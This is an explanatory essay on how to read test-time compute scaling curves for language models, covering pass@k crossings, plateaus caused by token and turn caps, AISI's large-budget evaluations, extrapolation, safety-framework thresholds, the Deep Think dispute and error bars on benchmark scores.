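Distillation doesn't always raise the whole curve, however. Ge and colleagues studied a form in which the student writes its own attempts and a teacher rates each token. In mathematics, accuracy with one attempt rose but coverage at 1,024 attempts fell in 10 of 16 combinations of teacher and benchmark with one training set, and in 12 of 16 with another. In programming and factual questions, none of the 16 combinations showed this reversal with either training set, and in one case the gain grew from 2.3 points at one attempt to 18.8 at 512. They also prove that a reversal can occur even when the teacher is better than the student at every question. Curves can therefore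 cross after any training that helps on some questions and hurts on others, not just after reinforcement learning.

### What a crossing establishes

If the gap is larger than the sampling error, a crossing shows that training improved the model at small *k* but reduced the number of questions it solves at least once at large *k*. That reduction matters to someone who has a reliable verifier and can run hundreds of attempts, but it matters little to someone who takes the first answer. Even with a verifier, the crossing point may not be where the base model becomes the better choice, because if one model writes longer answers, it uses more compute for the same number of attempts.

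The totals can also hide new successes. In a sample of programming problems that Yue and colleagues list, the trained model solved 20 and its starting model solved 23, but the trained model's 20 included one the starting model never solved.

A crossing also doesn't show that training added no ability, because "ability" has no clear meaning here without a specified number of attempts. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. If training raises the success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in three, the base model could already solve it in a strict sense, but all of its attempts would fail about 90% of the time even if it had 1,024 of them, so for almost any user the trained model can do something new.

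The experiments also used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, often after only hundreds of training steps, so they are weak evidence about commercial models with far more training.

The same caution applies when the curves do not cross. A question that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts will look impossible for it in 94% of tests with 64 attempts. Some of the five questions that Zhai and colleagues' agent gained may be like this, and running more attempts could bring the two curves back together.

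## Judging where a curve ends, flattens or falls

Every test-time compute curve ends where the evaluator stopped adding compute. If the score is still rising there, the last point is a lower bound on what the model can do. For example, if a model solves 40% of tasks with 1 million tokens per task and 50% with 10 million, it can solve at least about half of them, but the plot doesn't show how many it would solve with 100 million.

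A curve may level off because the model has nothing useful left to try, because the remaining tasks have faulty answer keys, or because a rule of the test stopped the model from using the extra compute. In the last case, the plateau doesn't show the model's limit and would disappear if the evaluator changed the rule.

Plateaus are easiest to judge on a log-x plot, since a line that is straight there seems to flatten on an ordinary axis. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of a log-x plot as

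(score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log10(2),

which is the number of points that a tenfold increase would add at that rate. They call the remaining growth weak if it is below 1 point. A model that scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 61.5% with 10 million is still gaining 5 points per tenfold increase, although the two dots look almost level.

A few late successes can determine whether a curve counts as rising. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, one success in the second half of the budget adds about 0.7 points to this slope, so two are enough. On the study's 12 FrontierMath problems, a single late success adds 5.5 points.

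### Limits other than tokens

A larger token budget has no effect if another limit stops the model first. Evaluators who use SWE-Bench Pro usually cap the agent at 50 to 250 turns, where a turn is one step in which the agent calls the model and acts on its output. McFadyen and colleagues estimated from their own runs that models use about 473,000 tokens in 50 turns and 16 million in 250. With a cap of 50 turns, the curve would go flat at around half a million tokens, even if the evaluator had allowed 30 million. Terminal-Bench limits time instead, with a median limit of 15 minutes per task.

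Readers who see a plateau often can't tell whether such a limit applied. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 papers, model announcements and leaderboards that report scores on their benchmarks. Of these, 42 gave no token budget, 47 gave no time limit and 57 gave no cap on turns. Some of the tests may have had no such limits.

### AISI's tests with large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues tried to remove as many of these limits as they could. When an attempt grew beyond 130,000 tokens, their software replaced the earlier part with a summary the model wrote, so the attempt could continue past the context window. A model could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt.

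The study covers 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. In the main experiment, six of them (three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI) worked on five benchmarks. Each model tried each task ten times, five with feedback on its answers and five without. The study also uses earlier AISI data from two tests of hacking ability. One is a set of 71 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system and find a hidden string. Ten models attempted these with up to 50 million tokens. The other is The Last Ones, the simulated 20-hour, 32-step attack on a company network, which five models attempted with up to 100 million tokens.

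The table shows how much the average score in the main experiment rose between the largest budget that published tests typically use and AISI's own. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | AISI's budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
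| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench's score rose by only 1.3 points, but the budget grew by only 37%. McFadyen and colleagues are right both to call the gain limited and to list Terminal-Bench among the clearest cases in which their budget was too small. The FrontierMath gain is less certain than it looks, because 11.7% of 12 problems is only 1.4 problems.

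AISI's July 2026 post gives larger figures. Between 1 million and 10 million tokens, scores rose about 25% on the two software benchmarks and about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, though the budget for Humanity's Last Exam stopped at 5 million. The software figure is larger mainly because it starts from 1 million tokens instead of 7.3 or 16 million. The post doesn't specify whether the percentages are points or relative increases. If they come from the same data as the table, the 22% has to be relative, because the score on Humanity's Last Exam rose only 11.9 points from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. A rise from 34% to about 42% would fit.

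By the 1-point rule, all six models on Terminal-Bench and all ten on the capture-the-flag challenges were still improving at the cap. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept rising. Two of the five models levelled off on The Last Ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

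HealthBench scores were flat for every model beyond the benchmark's usual 16,000 tokens, but the way attempts ended makes it hard to conclude that more compute doesn't help with medical questions. To avoid wasting tokens, the software stopped an attempt when a model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, every HealthBench attempt ended this way and none came near 10 million tokens, so the right-hand part of the curve describes attempts that had already stopped.

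Other ways of using the compute did help on HealthBench. Allowing several submissions instead of one added 14 points, nearly all of it at small budgets. When McFadyen and colleagues split the full budget among ten separate attempts, the share of questions with at least one answer that reached a middling score rose from 50% to 78%. This is a gain in coverage, so a patient would still need someone to pick the better answer, but it shows that the plateau applies to a single long attempt under these rules. The team also lists a lack of medical knowledge and the limits of the model that graded the answers as possible causes of the plateau.

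Newer models generally reached higher scores at the cap, mostly because they could solve more tasks and solved them more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that the share of tasks a model could solve at least twice rose between the oldest and newest models by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the capture-the-flag challenges and 25 on Terminal-Bench, but only 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. On the capture-the-flag tasks they could solve, the newest models needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest, but token use showed no clear change on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. According to AISI's post, newer models also do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

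### What feedback adds to the curve

The gains in the table combine two conditions. In one, the software showed the model whether each submission was right and ended the attempt at the first right answer. In the other, the software confirmed only that it had saved the model's answer.

This oracle feedback made a large difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where scores rose by 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. The first submission was often wrong, and later ones added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, later submissions added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, the effect of feedback was too small to distinguish from chance.

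Even the curves without feedback don't show what a user would get. A model earns credit if any of its submissions is right, but a user without a checker has to act on one answer, usually the last. SWE-Bench Pro is an exception, because models that found a right answer stayed with it. In a small pilot on some of the other benchmarks, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the credit lost under stricter scoring.

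Curves with feedback are fairly realistic for programming and hacking, because a programmer can run tests after each try and an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked. This makes it less of a problem that AISI has data only with feedback for the two hacking benchmarks. Someone who asks an expert-level question about ancient languages has no such signal, so the Humanity's Last Exam curve with feedback overstates what that person can expect.

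### Why a cap hides the longest tasks first

Long tasks take more tokens, so a fixed budget can cut them off while leaving short ones unaffected. Across 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any tested agent needed to solve a task rose roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a skilled person, though with wide variation.

The exact relation between task length and tokens needed is unclear. AISI reports a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, but also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. If the exponent applies to human time, the round figures rise much faster than the power law allows. Even with an exponent of 1, a one-minute task that takes 5,000 tokens would correspond to 300,000 for an hour and 12 million for a 40-hour week. The comparison also includes only tasks that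 some agent solved, so it omits long tasks that need more tokens than any budget allowed.

A token cap can also make progress look slower than it is. Suppose agents need 1 million tokens for each hour of human work, an old model can handle tasks of up to 2 hours, and a new one can handle tasks of up to 16 hours. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the old model manages 2 hours and the new one 2.5, so an eightfold improvement looks like a 25% gain. With a cap of 50 million, the full improvement is visible.

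AISI found something similar on its capture-the-flag challenges. For each model, it estimated an 80% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 at the current frontier, and from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one other recent model. About 8% of the challenges were solved only at budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

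The trend over time also depended on the token budget. AISI had earlier estimated that the frontier horizon was doubling every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released in the year before the July post, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Applying that difference to the earlier estimate gives a doubling about every 3 months, but this is only a rough guide because the two figures cover different periods. AISI also obtained the smaller-budget horizons by cutting off longer runs, so the models had no 2.5-million-token limit to adjust to.

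### Curves that fall

A curve that AISI draws from one long run can't fall, so evidence that extra reasoning does harm has to come from separate runs or stricter scoring. McFadyen and colleagues cite *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), in which Gema, Hägele and colleagues built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. Some were easy counting questions padded with irrelevant details, which distracted Claude models more the longer they reasoned. The team designed the tasks to bring out this effect, so the result shows that it can happen but not how common it is on ordinary benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues also cite *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), but that paper concerns long conversations rather than long reasoning.

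Humanity's Last Exam is a less artificial example. Its developers reported that accuracy peaks at about 16,000 reasoning tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues set that as the limit for each call to a model. Yet their models' scores on the same benchmark kept rising well beyond 64,000 tokens per question, because a model could make many calls and submit new answers. The peak therefore applied only to one unbroken stretch of reasoning, and more compute could still raise scores. Some of the later gain comes from lenient scoring, which counts a question as correct if any submitted answer is right.

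Models from 2026 still lose points at higher settings in some tests, but often for reasons other than reasoning length. The losses that Sun and colleagues found may be chance, and Gemini 4 Neon's fall at extra-high effort probably came from the 25-minute time limit. The HealthBench attempts in which models abandoned right answers are closer to what Gema and colleagues described, and two of those models are from early 2026. None of these studies reran Gema and colleagues' tasks, so it is unclear whether the newest models still fail on them.

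When a published curve falls, readers can judge whether the fall is real by checking how the failed attempts ended. If many ran out of time or tokens, those limits may have caused the fall, just as a turn cap can cause a false plateau. If the attempts reached a right answer and then ended with a wrong one, more compute did make the result worse.

### Extending a curve past its last point

Large tests are expensive. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that some evaluations of leading models now need hundreds of millions of tokens. Evaluators would save a lot of money if they could run a cheap test and extrapolate the curve from its results.

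A curve may flatten once a model uses more compute per task than it did in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, calls gains beyond that point "compute extrapolation" and separates them from gains up to it. If a model never reasoned for more than 100,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, a million tokens may not help it at all. Tillman thinks this was true of o1 and of R1, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He believes developers began to get past this limit only in the year before his November 2026 essay, and perhaps only in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where a model can recognise partial progress.

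To keep a few unusually long training tasks from distorting the boundary, Tillman places it at the amount *N* for which 99% of training compute went to tasks that used no more than *N* each. Let *f* be the curve that fits a model's scores below *N*. At a larger amount *C*, the score is

*f*(*N*) + *p* × [*f*(*C*) − *f*(*N*)],

where *p* is the share of the predicted gain that actually arrives. Suppose *f* rises by 20 points per tenfold increase and reaches 50% at *N* = 100,000 tokens. It predicts 90% at 10 million. If the model scores 70% there, *p* is 0.5. If *p* is 1, the old line continues unchanged, and if it is 0, the curve goes flat at *N*. Tillman also defines a ceiling, the multiple of *N* at which the score stops rising, and suspects that many methods will have a very high one or none.

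Developers don't publish *N*, so a reader who sees a straight line end at 100,000 tokens can't tell whether the boundary is just past the last point or far to the right of it.

The choice of formula also matters. METR (2026) describes two common patterns, a straight line on a log-x plot and a power law, in which each tenfold increase in spending multiplies the result by the same factor. Suppose an agent saves a company 2 hours of work for $10 and 4 hours for $100. Both patterns fit those two points exactly, but at $10 million the straight line gives 14 hours and the power law gives 128. A percentage score can't follow a power law for long because it can't exceed 100%, but time saved, profits and time horizons have no such limit.

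In *RL for LLMs*, slides for a Stanford course, Brown (2026) proposes such projections for safety tests. Brown argues that because these tests typically cost less than $100, while a determined state could spend $10 million on running a model, evaluators should project what models could do at the larger budget. The projections would also give early warning, because a capability that costs $1 million today "might cost $100 next year". That fall would be much faster than the average 13-fold annual fall that Roodman and Bye measured. At their rate, $1 million would become about $77,000 after a year, and reaching $100 would take about three and a half years.

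Projecting from $100 to $10 million extends the line across five more tenfold increases. If the measured slope is wrong by 3 points per tenfold increase, the projection is wrong by 15 points, even if the line stays straight. AISI's long hacking runs don't bring the measurements much closer to $10 million. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 for the earlier evaluation, which allowed up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones.

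The evidence that such projections work is strongest for repeated sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues forecast coverage at thousands of attempts from far fewer, which was possible because each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. A single long attempt has no such regularity. If no model completes The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, a curve of completions up to 20 million is a flat line at zero, and no formula can predict from it where the successes will begin. An evaluator can instead extend a curve of completed steps, but the last steps may be harder to reach than the first.

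Past models aren't a reliable guide to where the next one's curve will flatten. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, while the gain per token shows no consistent trend. McFadyen and colleagues found steeper curves in newer models on FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the capture-the-flag challenges, but little or no such pattern on their other three multi-task benchmarks.

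In its July post, AISI lists as an open question whether low-compute runs can predict high-compute ones, and it is working on methods. Brown concedes in the slides that if models operate for months, the only way to be sure what they will do after a month is to run them for a month. For now, a projection over one further tenfold increase in compute is a reasonable guess if the curve is straight and no known limit lies ahead. A projection over five tenfold increases is a scenario to plan for, and if it shows no dangerous capability, that is weak evidence of safety.

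### Safety thresholds and the Deep Think dispute

If a preparedness framework ties safeguards to a level of ability but doesn't fix a token budget, the same model can reach that level at one budget and miss it at another. Suppose a rule applied to any model with an 80% horizon of at least 8 hours on hacking tasks. On AISI's figures, the frontier horizon would be 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, well below the threshold, and 14 hours with 50 million, well above it.

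Google's policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, sets critical capability levels for dangers such as cyberattacks and adds a margin by setting a lower alert threshold for each. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the safety and performance summary for that model, says that when a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes the models it develops before the next regular test will stay below the critical level. Google also tests when it detects a significant jump in capability. In February 2026, people disputed whether a mode that uses more compute counts as such a jump.

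Gemini 3's Deep Think mode works on each question for much longer than the ordinary Gemini model. An early version scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but it cost 100 times as much to run, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* later reported that an updated version scored 84.6% on the same benchmark and 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

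Google published no safety results with the update. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Mowshowitz collects the reactions, including that of Nathan Calvin, who called the omission "nuts" given the jump in capability. Calvin warned that it would create bad incentives if companies that disclose nothing escape the scrutiny that others face. After correcting an earlier statement, Google said that the update's greater capability didn't trigger the framework's requirements, but that it had done additional safety testing anyway and would share the results soon.

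Brown thought the critics were missing the real problem. Anyone willing to build a system around an existing model and spend even more on it could already go far beyond Deep Think, so testing each new mode at release would add little protection. Most safety policies date from around 2023, before extra test-time compute mattered much. Brown proposed measuring what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of compute and a very good set-up. If Google had tested Gemini 3 Pro that way, releasing Deep Think probably wouldn't have changed the risk much, beyond giving casual users easier access.

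Mowshowitz replied that the release needed testing either way. If Google's set-up was no better than what outsiders could build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with something like it from the start. If the set-up was better, it needed its own tests. He added that much of the difficulty in spending $1,000 usefully is working out how, and that a finished product removes that obstacle for people with bad intentions.

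Both sides wrongly assumed that the update was the old model with more compute. According to Mowshowitz, it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a new model Google released shortly afterwards. The scores fit that account. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think, so about 46 of the 53.5 points between Gemini 3 Pro and the updated Deep Think came with the new model. The early version of Deep Think had gained 14 points from a hundredfold increase in spending, or 7 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining 53.5 points from compute alone would have taken more than seven tenfold increases.

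Brown's general point holds, since AISI's results show that a threshold is incomplete without a budget. But the critics had the stronger case on this release, because users were getting a new model and a large jump in capability is a reason to test under any reading of the framework.

Google DeepMind's Deep Think results, published with Gemini 3.1 Pro, don't support the assumption that more compute always means more danger. The model stayed below the critical levels in all five areas. In cybersecurity, where Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for cost, and showed no higher capability "even at high levels of inference". AISI's hacking curves rose with budget, but AISI was letting an agent work longer on a task, and reasoning longer before answering may not have the same effect. Google DeepMind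 doesn't state how much compute "high" means, so outsiders can't place the result on a curve or tell whether Brown's $1,000 test would have given the same result.

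## Estimating the sampling error of a curve

Most test-time compute plots have no error bars, but a reader who knows the number of questions can estimate them. If a model scores *p* on *n* questions with one attempt at each, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured score and the true one) is about

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error beside every score. The paper treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set of similar ones. A score of 50% on the 30 questions of one year's AIME has a standard error of 9.1 points, so the 95% interval, which extends about two standard errors each way, runs from 32% to 68%. At the same score, the standard error is 5 points on 100 questions and 2.2 points on 500.

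Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the formula's error bars are usually too narrow on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. The problem is clearest at a perfect score. If a model answers all 30 questions correctly, the formula gives an error of zero, although a model with a true success rate of 90% would get all 30 right about 4% of the time.

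A set of similar questions also gives less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems, each a variant of a template. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points when each set used 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when it used ten templates with ten variants of each. The usual 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the true score only about half the time.

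### Two sources of error

The standard error reflects both which questions the benchmark happens to contain and how the model's random attempts at them turn out. More attempts per question reduce only the second source of variation.

Miller works through a case in which the model's success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With one attempt per question, a third of the variance (the square of the standard error) comes from the choice of questions and two thirds from the attempts. For 30 questions, that gives these standard errors:

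| Attempts per question | Error for these 30 questions | Error for similar questions in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 points | 9.1 points |
| 4 | 3.7 points | 6.5 points |
| 10 | 2.4 points | 5.8 points |
| 64 | 0.9 points | 5.4 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.3 points |

Which column applies depends on the claim. If a developer says that a model scores 50% on AIME 2025, the middle column shows how far the score might move in a rerun. If the developer says that the model can solve half of all problems of this kind, the right-hand column applies, and going from 10 attempts to 64 hardly reduces the error. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, add that no number of attempts can correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks. The choice of questions matters less when the questions are important in themselves. Wang (2025), in *Measuring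 all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of important open problems, where a solution matters even if the model would fail on other problems.

A model's score can vary widely between runs by chance alone. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) shows OpenAI's o3-mini scoring anywhere from 70% to 100% in single runs on AIME 2025. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs for nine small open models, each run 20 times. If the attempts were independent, the standard deviation on 30 questions could not exceed 9.1 points, so the 15-point figure is probably a range, or else something affected whole runs at once. The paper also reports that, for one small model on AIME 2024, the published gains from several training methods were no larger than the spread of the model's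 scores before that training. It recommends averaging at least ten runs.

### Why a smooth curve can still be wrong

Points on a curve often share the same attempts, so their errors are correlated. Suppose an evaluator makes 64 attempts at each of 30 questions and plots coverage. On one question the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, but by luck one of these 64 succeeds. The question's true coverage at 64 attempts is 6%, which should add 0.2 points to the benchmark score, but the lucky success makes it add 3.3. The usual formula for pooled attempts counts the question as *k*/64 solved at *k* attempts, so the effect of this one success grows steadily along the curve and looks like a gain from more compute.

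Best-of-k curves are smooth for a similar reason. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) point out in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* that increasing the number of attempts from *k* to *m* changes the returned answer only if the highest-scoring attempt comes after the first *k*, and the chance of that is at most 1 − *k*/*m*. Going from 32 to 33 attempts, the chance is at most about 3%. Neighbouring points are nearly the same measurement, so readers can infer little from a curve's smoothness about how far the whole curve might be from the truth.

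The right-hand end of a coverage curve is often the least certain part. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) measured a model on AIME 2024 with 16 separate sets of eight attempts per question. Across the sets, the standard deviation was 2.0 points for pass@1 and 5.5 points for coverage at eight attempts. For each question, a set gives eight results to average for pass@1 but only one result for coverage at eight attempts.

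If each point comes from a separate run, the size of the curve's wobble gives a rough idea of the error from randomness in the model's attempts. It doesn't show the error from the choice of questions, because every run uses the same ones. Wang makes this point about plots of score against training time, and it applies equally to test-time compute.

Shared errors partly cancel when a reader subtracts one point from another on the same curve, so the rise between them can be more certain than the height of either. Curves for different models don't share attempts, so errors from sampling attempts don't cancel between them. Ousherovitch and Tewari report a standard error with every score. Their coverage figures rise smoothly from 1 to 64 attempts for every model. At 64 attempts, the three models they trained specifically for coverage score 63.8%, 66.2% and 67.6%, but each score has a standard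 error of 2.1 points, so the figures don't settle the order of models with neighbouring scores.

### Choosing a budget after seeing the curve

A reader who picks the highest point on a curve will tend to pick one whose error raised its score. Suppose a model's true score is 60% at all five of its effort settings, and separate runs measure each with an independent error of 3 points. The highest of the five measurements will average about 63.5%. If the evaluator then reruns only that setting, the new score will average 60%. The effect is smaller when points share attempts, because their errors tend to go in the same direction.

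Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measures it on leaderboards, where readers pick the best of many models instead of the best of many budgets. On SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks and 173 entries, the paper estimates that luck accounts for 0.9 points of the top score of 79.2%. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven of those times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated overstatement ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

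An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing the budget on some questions and reporting its score on others. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) develops a method of this kind for prompts that developers tune on benchmark questions. Alternatively, the evaluator can draw a band wide enough to contain the whole true curve. Ordinary 95% intervals are too narrow for this, because each allows a 5% chance of error at its own point. If 64 such intervals were independent, all of them would be right only about 4% of the time. The chance is higher when the points share attempts, but still below 95%.

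If the band covers every budget, a reader can safely choose a budget after looking at the curve. A budget can't be the best if its upper limit is below another budget's lower limit.

### What a trustworthy curve costs

Sarkar and Baichoo worked out how many answers such a band needs. Their main example covers 100 questions at every budget from 1 to 64 attempts. One run of 64 answers per question, 6,400 in total, is enough to draw the curve without bias. A standard design with a fixed sample size and exact binomial intervals needs 30 such runs, or 192,000 answers, to bound all 64 points to within 1/32 (about 3.1 percentage points) with 95% confidence. About ten runs would be enough for a single budget chosen in advance, by the simple formula.

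If the target is the score on these 100 questions, most of the 192,000 answers are spent reducing an uncertainty that doesn't exist. Suppose a model always gets 50 of the questions right and always gets the other 50 wrong. Its score is exactly 50%, and one run is enough to measure it. But a binomial interval uses only the total number of right answers, so it is just as wide for this model as for one that gets 50 right by guessing at random. In the stored answers that Sarkar and Baichoo analysed, differences between questions typically made up about three quarters of the variance at 64 attempts.

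Their method therefore makes two fresh runs on every question and compares the results. If they agree on nearly every question, the band can narrow quickly. If they often disagree, the method collects more pairs. The rate of disagreement measures the randomness within each question without requiring a good estimate of the question's difficulty first. The method also stops testing a budget once its interval is narrow enough, so later runs can be shorter.

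Sarkar and Baichoo tested this on 100 science, engineering and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna without extended reasoning. For best-of-k, they used as the verifier the average log probability the model had assigned to the tokens of its own answer.

| Curve | Answers needed for the band | Score at 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-k | 79,133 | 76.7% |
| Coverage | 60,467 | 96.0% |
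| Majority vote | 62,267 | 78.7% |

Generating the answers for the best-of-k band cost $1.91, compared with $4.61 for the fixed design. A single attempt scored 73.6%, and using 64 attempts raised coverage by 22 points but best-of-k accuracy by only 3. The gap between the two curves at 64 attempts is therefore about 19 points, and more than 12 points with at least 90% confidence after allowing for the width of both bands. Sampling error can't explain why best-of-k accuracy is so far below coverage, though some of the coverage on multiple-choice questions is probably lucky guessing.

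The team also tested the bootstrap, a common shortcut that estimates error by resampling the answers already collected. On stored answers for which the exact curve was known, a 95% bootstrap band missed some part of the curve in 58 of 925 runs (6.3%), slightly more than the roughly 46 expected. But this test used far more answers than a typical published curve is based on, so it doesn't show how well the bootstrap works with a single run per question. The paired method missed in none of 3,255 runs.

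Pairing doesn't always reduce the number of answers needed. It begins with two full runs on every question, which is wasteful if a rough band is enough. When Sarkar and Baichoo relaxed the precision to 1/16, their method needed more answers than the most efficient alternative on all 185 held-out test sets.

The bands also apply only to the listed questions. To cover similar questions in general, Sarkar and Baichoo add an allowance that depends on the number of questions. For 100 questions and 64 budgets, it is about 20 points in each direction. This is a cautious upper bound, but it is more than six times the width achieved with the 79,133 answers, and only adding more questions can reduce it.

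### When a difference is too small to interpret

Two models that answer the same questions share some sampling error, because an easy set raises both scores. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one attempt per question, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is usually about the same as that of one model's score. If the models answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 times that of one score.

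This gives a simple rule. Calculate the standard error from the number of questions and a score midway between the two curves, and don't interpret a gap smaller than twice that figure. If both curves average at least ten attempts per question, half the threshold is reasonable. In Miller's example with 198 questions, ten answers per question instead of one cut the smallest difference an evaluator could reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. For scores near 50% on the same questions, the rule gives these thresholds:

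| Questions | One attempt per question | Ten or more attempts per question |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 points | 9 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 5 points |
| 500 | 4.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |

The first column is safer to use for coverage or a majority vote measured on a single group of *k* attempts per question, because each question again gives only one result.

In the dispute over Grok 3, o3-mini scored 86.6% on the 30 questions of AIME 2025 and Grok 3 scored 77.3%. At those scores, the threshold for a meaningful gap is 14 points for single attempts and 7 for averages. The 9.3-point gap is meaningful if both scores are averages over many attempts, but doubtful if o3-mini's score is 26 right answers out of 30 in one run. The 4.6-point gap between o3-mini and Grok 3 mini is too small either way.

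The rule applies to a budget that the reader chose before looking at the plot, because the widest gap between two curves is partly due to luck. Leads at ten neighbouring budgets may all depend on the same attempts or questions, so they don't count as ten separate confirmations. A benchmark built from a few templates also needs a higher threshold. In Qiu's test with ten templates, the true error was nearly three times what the simple formula gives.

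## What to report with a plot, and one plot read in full

Readers can estimate missing error bars and look up token prices themselves, but they can recover little else that a plot omits. The table lists the minimum that a developer or evaluator should report with a curve.

| Detail | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Unit and numbers on the compute axis | Without them, nobody can work out a cost or place another model on the plot |
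| Accuracy measure | Coverage can be twice the majority-vote score on the same set of answers |
| Attempts behind each point | They determine both the compute used and the random error |
| Verifier and feedback | A user can't reproduce a score that relied on the answer key |
| Budget cap, including limits on turns and time | A cap can cause a false plateau |
| Cost, with prices and their date | Prices for the same tokens can change tenfold within months |
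| Number of questions | More attempts can't make up for too few questions |
| Error bands, and what they cover | A band for these questions is narrower than one for all similar questions |
| An overlapping compute range for all models | Otherwise extra compute may explain the whole lead |

All of this fits in a caption. For an invented benchmark, it might read:

> The vertical axis shows pass@1 on 200 questions, with ten attempts at each. The horizontal axis shows average output tokens per attempt, including hidden reasoning. A private test suite graded the last submission, and the models got no feedback. Attempts stopped at 1 million tokens, with no limit on turns or time, and unfinished ones counted as wrong. At the largest budget, an attempt cost $4 with model A and $7 with model B, at list prices on 1 November 2026. The bands show 95% intervals for pass@1 on similar questions in general.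 Both models ran at every budget.

Published results seldom come close to this, and most of those that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed didn't even give a token budget.

### Noam Brown's proposals

In June 2026, Brown wrote an essay about this problem and discussed it in a podcast interview, No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026). Brown criticizes the benchmark grid, the table in a typical release post that gives one score for each model on each benchmark. One such grid made GPT-5.5 look barely better than GPT-5.4.

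Brown wants developers to plot scores against tokens, cost or time. If a benchmark has to produce a single number, its makers should set the same budget for every model. Brown also favours keeping some questions private, because developers can tune a model to any benchmark they can see.

Systems built from several models or several runs should be compared with a single model at the same compute budget. Brown points out that anyone can beat a model's published score by running it five times and having a judge pick the best response. Companies that route work among different models also report higher scores from consensus. Brown accepts that consensus beats each model's ordinary score, but asks whether it still beats a single model given the same total compute.

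Brown also wants safety frameworks to account for the budget. Leaving it out did not matter in the early frameworks, because GPT-3 could do little more with $10 million than with $10. Current models can do much more with the larger sum. In the interview, Brown declined to say whether developers should release a model that is dangerous only at a very large budget.

### Objections to reporting curves

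Evaluators have no agreed budget at which to stop. When Brown raises the problem, people usually suggest running each model until its score stops rising. That worked for older models, but Brown says GPT-5.5, with suitable software around it, can keep improving on some benchmarks for weeks. Stopping sooner means choosing which uses matter. A company that answers customers' questions in seconds and a laboratory that can wait a month for a proof need different parts of the curve, which is a reason to publish the curve rather than argue over one budget.

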